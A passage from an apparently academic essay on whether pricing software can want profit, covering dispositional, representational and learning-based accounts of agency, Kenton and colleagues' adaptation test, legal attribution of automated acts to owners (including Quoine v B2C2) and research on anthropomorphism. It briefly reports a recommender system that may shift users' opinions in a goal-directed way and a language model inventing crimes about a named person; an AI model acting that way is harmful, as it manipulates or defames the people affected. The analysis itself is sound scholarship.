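Dennett's view and the narrow dispositional view often lead to the same answers. Schwitzgebel calls Dennett's view a close cousin of dispositionalism, but says a crucial difference is that Dennett's view neglects feelings. For pricing software, a more important difference is whether having a want depends on it being useful to describe the software as having one.

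Suppose a learner settles on matching, and its rival keeps behaving the same way until the owner retires the program. The rule "copy the rival's last price" predicts every price the program charges after it settles. Saying that the program wants profit adds nothing to those predictions, so a strict reading of Dennett gives little reason to attribute the want. A dispositionalist would point out that the program would have changed its prices if costs had risen. That was true the whole time, whether or not anyone needed it to predict prices, and on the dispositional view it is part of what it meant for the program to want profit.

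Followers of Dennett can reply that a good interpretation must also predict what the program would do in untried situations. This brings the two views very close, but they still disagree about what explains what. Dennett holds that the interpretation's success makes it true that the program has the want, while the dispositionalist holds that the interpretation succeeds because the program already has the dispositions.

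Anyone who holds the dispositional view has to say which untried situations count. Dispositions hold only when other things are equal, and Schwitzgebel notes that a parent who wants good grades will not encourage homework while the house is on fire. Similarly, a pricing program that does not respond to a rise in costs because its data feed has failed may still want profit. But if a program that works well for headphones fails when its owner uses it to sell airline tickets, it is unclear whether it lacks the want or the conditions are just unsuitable. We have a fairly stable idea of what is normal for people, but for software we mostly have the designer's specification. The view then depends partly on the designer's purposes, though it was supposed to concern only the system.

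### The demand for an internal representation

Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, calls this kind of account "superficial", meaning that it is based on patterns of action, thought and feeling rather than on what produces them. He imagines aliens who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, make plans to get more of it and enjoy having it. Most people would say that these aliens value molybdenum over gold, even if the aliens turned out to be made entirely of balsa wood.

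Representationalists would examine a system's internal states, because they think wanting something requires an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in causing action. Fodor's version has three conditions. The states must have contents that can be evaluated, so that a belief can be true or a desire satisfied. They must cause things. And ordinary generalisations about beliefs and desires must be largely true of them, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want.

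The fixed script has no obvious candidate for such a state. A programmer could add a comment to the file reading "goal: maximise profit", but the computer would ignore it. The Q-learning shop has better candidates, since each entry in its table estimates future profit, can be accurate or inaccurate, and helps determine the price. But an entry looks more like a belief about what a price will earn than a desire to earn it. The best candidate for the desire is the profit figure that the learning rule uses to revise the table.

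That candidate would qualify under one theory of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Schroeder argues from neuroscience that desiring something means using representations of it to drive learning from rewards. On this theory, action and pleasure are only typical effects of desires, so a creature that could neither move nor feel might still have desires. The entry acknowledges that this seems outlandish at first. But the theory fits a Q-learning program unusually well, provided that a number recording profit is enough to represent profit.

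A language-model agent can meet Fodor's conditions more easily than either of the other programs. *AI Wellbeing* discusses software characters in a simulated town whose memories and goals are English sentences in a text file. One character's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the character invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. The sentence in the file stated the goal and helped cause the behaviour. An instruction to maximise profit can play the same role in a pricing agent, although the owner wrote that instruction.

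So the demand for representations is stricter than the dispositional view in principle, but it doesn't exclude software as such. Schwitzgebel also objects to it with the example of Andi. A future brain scan finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" stored among Andi's beliefs, yet Andi says that newborn giraffes are about three feet tall and is astonished to hear otherwise. It would be strange to insist that Andi believes the sentence. The equivalent for a shop would be a language model that had "maximise profit" in its instructions but never adjusted a price to earn more. The dispute is still open. In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) contest Schwitzgebel's claim that he can handle in-between cases better than representationalists can.

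### Functions and goals in machine learning

A system can do a job without pursuing a goal. The heart's function is to pump blood, and it can do that well or badly, but nobody thinks of it as an agent. Butlin (2022) uses this distinction in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* to separate two ways of training software.

In supervised learning, each training example comes with the correct answer. AlexNet, an image classifier, received labeled pictures and was adjusted to make the right label more likely next time. Its output for one picture had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward instead of the correct answer, and its actions affect the situations it will face later. It may have to accept a poor reward now to reach a situation where better ones are available. Butlin argues that a system has goals, and so is an agent, only if it has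 learned to produce its outputs through a process sensitive to how useful they are for reaching later rewards. AlexNet has the function of classifying pictures but, by this standard, has no goals.

The matching script has a function too, since its owner chose it to match prices. The Q-learning shop can have a goal in Butlin's sense. When a low price today leads to a low rival price tomorrow, the learning rule passes part of tomorrow's loss back to the entry for today's low price. The program can then learn to give up an extra profit of 3 now because of the loss that would follow. If the designer set the discount factor δ to zero, the rule would pass nothing back, and the program would learn only which price earns the most immediately.

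Butlin denies that most programs for "bandit" problems are agents. A bandit problem is like choosing repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts. The program learns which machine pays best, but its choices never change the situation it faces next. A pricing program treats the market as a bandit problem if it keeps no record of its rival's prices and only learns which price earns most. Butlin's distinction is sensible for questions about collusion, where much of the theory concerns sellers who forgo profit now because of how a rival will respond. But it seems too strict as a general account of wanting profit, since the bandit program does learn to earn more.

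The account also makes a system's history matter. If someone trains a second program by supervised learning to imitate the Q-learning shop, the copy might match the original's prices in every situation, including untried ones. Butlin holds that the original is an agent and the copy is not, because sensitivity to later rewards shaped only the original. A strict dispositionalist would have to treat the two alike if their dispositions were the same.

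In 2022 Butlin also concluded that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs during training do not affect their later inputs. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning on long tasks, which could meet Butlin's condition. Even then, the model's goal would come from those tasks, and it might never have been rewarded for setting a profitable price before it was deployed in the shop.

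Some programs choose actions by looking ahead with a model of their environment, as a pricing program would if it predicted its rival's reaction to each price before choosing one. According to Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, reinforcement learners of this sort may be capable of something that could reasonably be called acting for reasons. The table-based shop would have a more minimal kind of agency.

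### The adaptation test

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, turn the dispositional idea into an experiment. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would probably set a different one if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe would not change if someone widened the pipe, so it does not block the pipe in order to stop the water.

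This departs from measures based on actual behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that a test like Orseau and colleagues', which compares an intentional description with a mechanical one, is based only on what a system does and could wrongly classify the rock as an agent. The matching script, with its perfect score for goal-directedness, could be misclassified in a similar way.

In their worked example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability

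0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. Now suppose that the ice becomes worse, and the mouse ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose 75% of the time. The two probabilities swap. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice should head left so as to slide right. A mouse with a mere habit of going right would keep going right.

A second experiment shows what the mouse wants for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse will stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that being on the right was only a means of getting cheese. The full procedure changes one part of the situation at a time, holds the others fixed, and records which changes make the system alter its policy. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this procedure correctly identifies which variables are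 decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. One assumption is that agents always respond optimally, which trial-and-error learners rarely do.

A thermostat fails this test on its own but passes when considered together with the process that created it. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But if the designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning. Most trained systems would behave differently only if someone retrained them in the changed environment, so the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not. The researchers think this shows that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

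Unlike Kenton and colleagues, Butlin still counts a system as an agent when it can no longer learn, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. They disagree partly about whether "agent" describes where a system's behaviour came from or how it would respond from now on. Kenton and colleagues' answer is more useful for predicting what prices will do after a market changes.

### The test in the two shops

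To apply the test to the matching shop, suppose first that the rival also matches and both prices are high. A price cut would be followed by a bad round, so it would not pay unless the owner discounted the future steeply. Then the rival prints a catalogue that commits it to the high price for a long period, so the shop's price no longer affects the rival's next one. The shop can now earn 13 in every round by charging low, while matching still earns only 10.

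| What the observer tests | Does the policy change? |
|---|---|
| Fixed script alone | No |
| Fixed script and the firm that maintains it | Yes, if the firm notices and rewrites the script |
| Program still learning | Yes, if it still sometimes tries the low price |
| Program frozen after training | No |
| Frozen program and its training process | Yes, after retraining |
| Language model | Perhaps, once someone tells it or it sees the pattern in past prices |

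The script charges a high price when its rival does. If the rival's price fell, the script's would fall too, but its policy would be the same. The learner's policy changes because its table entry for a low price had reflected the bad round that used to follow. When the learner tries a low price now, no bad round follows, and its learning rule gradually raises that entry until it exceeds the one for a high price. A frozen program has the same table but no longer revises it.

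The script's failure to undercut the rival doesn't rule out that it might want to match the rival's price and not care about profit. Altering the heater suggests a way to check. Suppose a fault on the shop's website reverses its prices, so that entering "high" displays the low price. Anything that wanted to match would start entering "low" whenever the rival was high. The script keeps entering "high" and fails to match every time. By this test, it doesn't want a match any more than it wants profit. A program still learning from profit would correct for the fault, provided it kept trying both entries.

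The mouse's second experiment can be adapted to test whether the learner wants high prices for their own sake. Suppose an insurer guarantees the shop a profit of 10 a round, whatever anyone charges. Every price now earns the learner the same reward, so it has no reason to consider how its price affects the rival's. A system that wanted high market prices for their own sake would still consider this. "The software wants the higher price" is therefore misleading even for a learner. In the sense this test measures, the learner is directed at profit, and high prices are a means it would drop as soon as they stopped increasing profit.

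The test therefore places the agent in the system if the program is still learning, in the training process if the program is frozen, and in the firm if the program is a fixed script. A language model may be an agent by itself, but how reliably such models revise their prices has to be tested by experiment.

### How much depends on the observer

The most obvious objection is that the answer depends on where the observer draws the boundary. Almost any tool passes the test if the observer includes enough of the people behind it. Kenton and colleagues accept that the choice of variables affects the result, using a thermometer as an example. If the observer includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether the readings are correct, the blueprint counts as the decision. Without the blueprint, the thermometer itself counts as the decision, because its makers would have built it differently if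 people used a different temperature scale.

The choice of boundary can even change the number of agents. In one common design for reinforcement learning, a component called the actor chooses actions, and another called the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of this design contains two agents, an actor whose goal is to choose actions the critic rates highly and a critic whose goal is to estimate reward accurately. A coarser model of the same software contains one agent that wants reward.

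It matters in advertising as well. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that uses a model of the user to recommend the content predicted to get the most clicks. An earlier analysis judged the design safe because the system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But engineers usually build such a model from past users' behaviour, so if people reacted differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. An observer can conclude that the system influences users in a goal-directed way, but only if they consider how the model is built rather than treating it as fixed.

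The test still isn't arbitrary, because once the observer has said what is inside the boundary, anyone can check whether it adapts. A reasonable policy would be to attribute the want to the smallest system that adapts. By that policy, the script would want nothing and the learner would want profit. But a larger system that includes the owner can adapt to more. If the owner decides to pursue market share for a year, the learner alone will keep pursuing profit until someone changes its reward.

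A harder problem is that someone has to decide which variables count as the system's policy and which count as its input, and for a language model this is unclear. When the owner adds "the rival's price is now fixed" to the instructions, the model may undercut. If the instructions are part of the policy, the policy has changed, but if they are an input, the model has only responded to new information under the same policy, as the script does when the rival's price falls. If the instructions count as policy, a script with an extra line reading "if told that the rival's price is fixed, charge low" would also pass this version of the test. If anything distinguishes a capable model from that script, it is the range of changes the model would handle that nobody had prepared it for, which a single experiment cannot establish.

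Kenton and colleagues do show how to derive the labels when the same situation repeats many times. In a bandit problem, the policy in each round depends on the previous round's choice and reward, and summarising these links gives the expected diagram of a decision aimed at the reward. They would therefore call a bandit program that keeps learning an agent, although Butlin generally would not.

The procedure has some gaps that matter for pricing. It treats two agents that share a goal as one, so two programs that both maximised the shops' joint profit would look like a single seller. It can also miss an agent whose decision affects its own goal only by changing another agent's policy. A seller who matches its rival's prices to teach it not to undercut relies on this kind of influence. The procedure would still detect this seller, because its price also affects its profit directly, but it would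 miss the strategy that matters most for collusion. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use such influence.

The test also needs a time limit. Kenton and colleagues have the change apply in every round and examine the policy after learning has settled down, which could take years. A learner that needs 100,000 half-hour rounds to adjust would take about five years and eight months, while an owner who reviews a fixed script every Monday will respond to the rival's catalogue within a week. Over decades, the scripts in use across an industry may adapt even if nobody rewrites one, because shops with unprofitable scripts eventually close. It would be odd to conclude that the industry wants profit in the way a shopkeeper does. For a question about this month's headphone prices, a limit of a few weeks seems reasonable. Under that limit, the slow learner and the script both fail,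 and the firm that can replace either of them passes.

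## The principal-attribution view: the wants belong to the owner

When a shop's pricing software raises the price of headphones, customers complain to the shop. They would not accept "the software wanted to" as an excuse, even if the software passed every test for wanting profit. On the principal-attribution view, which builds on this reaction, any want behind the higher price belongs to the shop.

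Legal scholars have developed much of this view, but they disagree about why it is right. Some deny that software has intentions, so only people's intentions count. Others think that intent in law is a tool for assigning responsibility, so a court can treat a program's conduct as intentional and attribute it to the owner without deciding whether the program really has intentions. The first position rests on a claim about software that could turn out to be false, while the second is a claim only about law.

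### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, hold that AI programs, or at least current ones, do not have intentions the way humans do. They think this creates a loophole, because liability often depends on what someone intended or knew, and a firm might escape it by giving a job to a program that intends and knows nothing. One of their examples is a language model that invents crimes when asked what crimes a certain person has committed. In the United States, a public figure suing for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That test makes no sense for a program that has no intentions.

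Their solution is to use objective standards, which compare what someone did, regardless of what they were thinking, with what a reasonable person would have done. Suppose a shop's pricing program starts charging some customers twice. A judge applying an objective standard would ignore whether the program meant to do it and ask whether a reasonable shop would have tested the program better or switched it off sooner.

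Ayres and Balkin would apply this standard to the people who design, maintain and use a program, even where a human who did the same thing would be liable only for acting knowingly or on purpose. They justify the difference by arguing that tests of what a person thought exist to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the defendant understood that he was putting others in fear. Without that requirement, people who were unsure where the legal line was might avoid saying lawful things. A program cannot be intimidated in this way, but its owner might give up a useful program for fear of being sued, so the argument is weaker when the owner is the one who pays.

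One argument for the premise that programs have no intentions comes from John Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality, which *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) discusses but does not rely on. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use the word that way, so its intentionality is derived. A thirsty person's desire for milk is about milk whether or not anyone interprets it, so its intentionality is original. Searle argued that computers have derived intentionality at most.

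The Q-learning shop shows why this is plausible. The number the program learns from measures profit only because the owner connected it to the shop's sales. If someone connected the same program to greenhouse sensors, it could learn to run the heaters so that tomatoes grew faster. On this argument, "the program wants profit" describes what the owner wants, and the program records that want as a shopping list does.

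Dennett rejects the contrast. He thinks natural selection gave people their purposes much as engineers give machines theirs, so human wants are no more original than a machine's. A simpler problem is that a want can come from somebody else and still belong to whoever has it now. An advertiser may make customers want shoes they had never heard of, but the want still belongs to the customers.

Searle's distinction also explains the program's reward better than its policy. The number is about profit because the owner connected it to sales, but nobody put the rule "charge high when the rival does" into the table. Gervais and Nay mention a similar finding that a neural network can spend thousands of training steps memorising answers to arithmetic problems, then quite suddenly switch to a general method. Gervais and Nay think this complicates the claim that any intentionality AI has comes entirely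 from its designers' choices.

### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay set Searle's distinction aside because it makes little difference in law. Courts have never required an intent to be original. They routinely recognise the intent of corporations and the acts of people with delegated authority, though everyone accepts that both are derivative.

They argue more broadly that legal intent has never depended only on what was in someone's mind. In the 1954 American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed that he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Someone who knows that an act is substantially certain to cause harm can be liable for intentional harm without wanting it. Even in criminal law, where a guilty mind matters most, judges and juries usually infer intent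 from conduct. Courts also convict corporations by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company or adding together what several employees knew.

If intent works this way for people and companies, a court can ask whether treating a program's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of a particular rule. Gervais and Nay propose five factors that favour doing so: the system acts on its own initiative, it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles (as AI agents did in their experiments), it encourages people to rely on it, nobody can explain its behaviour, and the owner uses it somewhere risky, such as finance.

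Initiative and persistence are relevant to whether a program wants anything, but the last two factors are not. A pricing program doesn't want profit more because its code is hard to understand or because it sells medicines rather than headphones. These are good reasons to hold an owner responsible for a program, since otherwise a firm could avoid liability by using software that nobody understands. Their inclusion confirms that Gervais and Nay are not offering a theory of wanting.

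They also accept that a program's conduct might count as intentional in a tort case, where someone seeks compensation for harm, but not in a criminal one. They see this as an advantage because the two kinds of case have different purposes. If the question were whether the program had a certain want, the answer could not depend on which court heard the case.

Gervais and Nay argue that responsibility always ends with a human or a firm, which is their reply to the possible objection that this effectively makes the program a legal person. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a US appeals court treated recommendations by TikTok's algorithm as TikTok's own expressive activity. The algorithm gained no rights or duties, and could not have paid damages.

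The two positions are close in practice. Ayres and Balkin also propose that courts should, where necessary, presume that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, although they don't believe programs intend anything. The positions differ more over a future program that clearly had intentions. Ayres and Balkin would need a new reason for relying on the owner's intentions instead, whereas Gervais and Nay already have one, because an employer can be responsible for employees whose intentions nobody doubts.

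### How an automated act becomes the owner's

An employer is generally liable for harm that employees wrongfully cause while doing their work, which can include much that the employer never specifically ordered. Gervais and Nay apply the same reasoning to software and conclude that owners should answer for more when they delegate more. An owner who installs the one-line matching script has left it nothing to decide. One who tells a language model to "optimise pricing" has given it a broad job and takes the risk of how it does that job, so it is no excuse that the software acted by itself. Ayres and Balkin add that owners can be liable for their own carelessness in training or supervising a program, and that replacing an employee with a program should not reduce the care owed to customers.

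Contracts raise a different problem, which is how a firm can agree to something that nobody there knows about. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, addresses this. Every U.S. state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, which the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* reproduces as state law, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or of the resulting terms. Gervais and Nay explain that the necessary intent comes from the owner's decision to use the system for transactions. The owner has agreed in advance to a kind of deal and need not have wanted any particular one.

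The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024 for countries to use in their own legislation. Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on whose act an automated action counts as. If they have not agreed, it is the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with "no independent will". The drafters left the word "decision" out of one article to avoid suggesting that a system could make one.

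That sounds like Ayres and Balkin's premise, but the rules don't depend on it. To identify the user, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action, without having to find out what that person was thinking. The drafters left judges to decide how to establish a party's state of mind when a system acts without human review. They had considered adding a rule for this, perhaps based on the system's design and the circumstances in which it was deployed.

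### A sale at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide this question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker. Its Quoter Program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place Quoine's orders. B2C2, an English firm, traded on the exchange with software written almost entirely by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen.

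Boonen's program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen also gave it a fallback price so that it could keep running if there were too few orders. For sales of ether, he first set the fallback price at a very high number of bitcoin, then reduced it to 50 and finally to 10. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the Quoter Program, which could no longer collect outside prices and stopped placing new orders for ether. By 19 April, few of the existing orders were left. That day, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which was worth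 about 12 bitcoin at the market price.

The next morning, Boonen sent Quoine an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a term and the other side knew it. But nobody at B2C2 knew the trades were happening. The trial judge compared the software to a kitchen blender, where any relevant intention is that of the person who put in the ingredients and turned it on. But trading software may act long after anyone has touched it, so the judge looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the program.

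The Court of Appeal agreed by four to one. The majority stressed that Boonen's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and could do only what he had programmed it to do. Neither side had known that these contracts would be made or on what terms, so the judges traced the program's output back to the person who had determined it. Quoine wanted the judges to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the sale. The judges refused because the parties had chosen to trade without meeting.

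They did extend the relevant period up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise, a programmer could write a program innocently, later discover that it was about to profit from someone's mistake, and leave it running.

The question was then whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit such mistakes. The courts found that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened. He thought sales at that price unlikely and had not considered in any detail how they might come about. The trial judge called his choice opportunistic but not sinister. The contracts were valid. (The majority also held that the customers had not been mistaken about a term of the contract. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly.)

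Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked whether every reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought that the sales resulted from a serious error. Boonen's email showed that he recognised the error at once. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and saw no reason why using them should oblige people to accept an obvious malfunction. An optional article in UNCITRAL's model law similarly prevents a party from relying on an automated action if the party knew or should have known that the other side could not reasonably have expected it. The article doesn't specify when the party must have known, so it might not have settled this case.

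The majority and Mance both looked for a human mind, but the majority examined what Boonen had actually thought beforehand, while Mance asked what a trader would have thought knowing the facts. The majority's method is better for finding out what someone wanted. It also shows how little anyone at B2C2 had wanted these particular sales. Boonen wanted a program that kept running and a price that would protect the firm in a crisis, and nobody at B2C2 had planned the contracts that entitled it to the 3,093 bitcoin.

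The method is harder to apply to software that learns. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Boonen chose the number 10, whereas the programmer of the Q-learning shop chose a formula and a reward and may have had no opinion about prices. That difference is a better place to draw the line than determinism, because the Q-learning shop is deterministic too once training has stopped and the program no longer picks prices at random. Working backwards from a high price leads to a table that the rival's behaviour helped to fill in. The longer time period helps more, because if an owner notices that the program is keeping prices high and leaves it running, a court can consider what the owner knew by then.

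### When the owner is a firm

Boonen was one person, and people could ask him what he had been thinking. But many owners of pricing software are companies, and it isn't obvious that a company wants anything either. If a company has only the wants that courts and customers attribute to it, then tracing the program's wants to the company just raises the same question about the company.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a company's wants cannot generally be reduced to those of the people who run it. Their argument uses a problem about voting, which a pricing decision can illustrate. Three directors agree that the firm should raise its price only if costs have risen permanently and customers will stay.

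| | Have costs risen permanently? | Will customers stay? | Raise the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director is consistent, the majority's answers contradict each other. If the board votes on the two reasons and does what they imply, the firm raises its price even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. If it votes only on the price, it has no coherent explanation for its decision. List and Pettit conclude that, to be rational, a group must sometimes hold positions that most of its members reject. On their view, a well-organised company can be an agent in its own right, with attitudes that are not just a tally of its members'.

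This preserves the idea that the company wants a higher price, but it also makes it harder to deny that software can want things. List and Pettit require an agent to represent how things are, to have motivations about how they should be, and to act when the two don't match. Their introductory example is a simple robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. If this kind of organisation is enough for a company to have wants, it is hard to see why it would never be enough for a pricing program that estimates demand and adjusts its prices to earn more. A defender of principal attribution could reply that companies are made of people who have original wants. But in the pricing example, most of those people didn't want the price rise.

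The alternative is to say that a company's wants are a legal fiction. Gervais and Nay are comfortable with this, since they only need someone to hold responsible. But then "the want belongs to the owner" can be a statement about responsibility even if no actual want exists. They also point out that in several US states an AI system can lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If such a company deployed pricing software, the software's owner would be a legal person whose daily decisions came from another program. A court could still collect damages from the company, but there might be no person who had wanted the price.

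### Designers, vendors and users

The people behind an automated system may want different things. Suppose a shopkeeper rents a pricing program from a vendor. The vendor wants sellers to renew their subscriptions and has noticed that they cancel after price wars, so the program avoids undercutting competitors by default. The programmer who wrote that setting just wanted to finish the job. The shopkeeper wants to clear old stock by the end of the month but never changes the default, so the price stays high.

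In this case the vendor wanted high prices to keep subscribers, but the shopkeeper, who is the program's owner in the sense used here, wanted a low price. Searle's distinction does not help us decide whether the program's behaviour derives from the intentionality of the shopkeeper, who chose the program, or of the vendor, who designed it for a different purpose.

Under UNCITRAL's model law, a sale at the high price would most likely be the shopkeeper's act, since the shopkeeper deployed the program and could have changed the setting. Other laws would govern any claim the shopkeeper has against the vendor. Ayres and Balkin would give each company in the chain duties that depend on its role, as with manufacturers that contribute to a finished product. Gervais and Nay likewise distinguish developers, who shape a system's objectives, from the firms that build it into their business, set its safeguards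 or rely on its output. These are sensible ways to divide responsibility. A court could order the vendor to pay 30% of the damages and the shopkeeper 70%, but it would be strange to divide the want in the same way.

This difficulty did not arise in *Quoine* because Boonen both wrote the program and ran the firm that used it. The majority referred to the knowledge of the programmer or "the person running the algorithm", and did not have to decide whose knowledge would count if one knew something the other didn't.

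### Who answers for a price and who wanted it

Gervais and Nay compare their approach with the law on animals. The keeper of a dog known to be dangerous may have to pay when it bites someone, and courts do not need to decide what the dog intended. Although the dog may well have wanted to bite and the keeper did not want it to, the keeper still has to pay, because the keeper chose to have the dog and could have controlled it.

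The same separation appears in a rule that Ayres and Balkin cite from American tort law. If people know that a consequence is substantially certain and go ahead anyway, the law treats them "as if" they had desired it. A shopkeeper who knows that the pricing program will overcharge some customers and leaves it running can be responsible for an overcharge, even if the shopkeeper regrets it. The words "as if" mean that this responsibility does not show that the shopkeeper wanted the overcharge.

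Principal attribution can determine who is responsible, at least once the law has identified the user and divided duties among the companies involved. It applies to both a one-line script and a capable language model, and it doesn't require first deciding between Dennett and the dispositionalists. But it cannot show that a program has no wants. Ayres and Balkin assume that current programs have none, and Gervais and Nay deliberately leave the question open.

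It can sometimes show what the owner wanted too, but only with evidence about the owner, such as Boonen's successive fallback prices and his explanations for them, or a shopkeeper's choice of a setting that maximises turnover. For a learning program, such evidence usually shows that the owner wanted profit, but it may contain nothing about the particular price, because the owner never considered it. In that case the owner can still be responsible for the price, but there is no evidence that the owner wanted it.

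## Why people see wants in markets and machines

People readily talk about what a market or a program wants without having a theory of wanting. If they mostly talked this way about things that do have wants, their talk would be evidence that markets and programs have them. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people see a want where there is one, divided by how often they see one where there is none. If this ratio is close to 1, even a vivid impression of a want is almost no evidence that it exists.

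### Cardboard triangles

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made an animated film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They showed it to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, usually people, and 19 told a connected story, often about two men fighting over a woman. The other student described only geometric shapes until near the end, when she called the large triangle "he".

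The other 33 all wrote that the large triangle tried to get out of the rectangle. The shapes were cardboard and had no wants, so about 97% of the film's viewers saw a want that wasn't there. Even if people never missed a real want, they would be at most 1 / 0.97, or about 1.03, times as likely to see a want where there is one as where there isn't. Seeing a want in something that moves as those shapes did is therefore almost no evidence that it has one.

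The viewers were still picking up a pattern. Heider and Simmel used words like "chases" in their own description of the film, because a purely geometrical one would have been too complicated. Dennett could accept that the pattern is real and deny that the triangle has wants, since predictions based on those wants stop working when the film ends. The triangle also fails the adaptation test. If the door had been on the other side, only Heider and Simmel could have changed the triangle's path, by making another film. They wanted to make a film, but they didn't want to catch the disc either. So an apparent want may belong neither to the thing that moves nor to the people behind it.

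Another 44 students watched the film in reverse, and all but two again described human actions. Their stories varied much more. In one, a man struggles with Fate and Evil, and in another, parents argue over a child. The descriptions of human actions are weaker evidence than they look, because the questionnaire asked what kind of person each shape was.

### What triggers the impression

One cue is movement that seems to start by itself. The shapes in the film set off without anything touching them, while the door moved only when a shape reached it. All 33 viewers described the shapes as moving the door, never the reverse. Another cue is pursuit. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* gives the example of a red circle that seems to want to catch a green one. A third is movement past an obstacle. According to Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006), in *Metaphors and the market*, even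 infants treat a shape that rises over an obstacle as acting. Children don't simply grow out of this, since nine-year-olds in *Children's Perception of Animacy* used more animate phrases for moving shapes than five-year-olds did.

The one-line script that copies a rival's price produces the first two cues. Its price changes without anyone visibly changing it, and on a chart it follows the rival's price as the red circle follows the green one. Coping with an obstacle is more informative because it suggests what the system would do if circumstances changed, which is what matters on the dispositional view. But an animator can stage that too, and a few weeks of ordinary prices may not include an obstacle.

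Apparent independence has a similar effect with robots. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment in which Kim and Hinds found that people gave a robot more blame or credit for a result when it behaved autonomously, even if that behaviour had not directly contributed to the result.

How people see a machine also depends on how much they know about it. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) discusses an experiment in which factory workers read about a robot. The workers found the robot more humanlike when it was called "Paul" and waited patiently through the lunch break than when it was called the "UR-5" and was in idle mode. A similar experiment with technology students did not find this effect, possibly because the students knew more about robots, although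 the methods also differed. In Petersen and Almor's own experiment, people with less experience of AI tended to hold an AI more responsible for a mistake (a correlation of −0.29). This fits a theory they draw on, that people treat a thing as an agent when they don't understand well how it works.

Dennett's view can accommodate this. A shopkeeper who can't read code may have no better way to predict a pricing program than to suppose that it wants profit. But Dennett judges that supposition by whether its predictions succeed, not by how many people find it natural. Levine's observation that operators ask what an AI agent was "trying to do" is therefore weak evidence that the agent was trying to do anything. People would probably ask the same question about a printer if they didn't know how it worked.

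### An index that climbs

Morris and colleagues studied the same habit in the stock market. They compared agent metaphors, which describe a price movement as a deliberate action ("the Nasdaq climbed higher"), with object metaphors, which describe it as something outside forces do to a thing ("the Nasdaq dropped off a cliff"). They chose indices such as the Dow and the Nasdaq over single shares because a sentence like "Apple picked up its pace" might refer to the company's managers. An index is an average of many share prices, so it has no managers whose wants a commentator could be describing.

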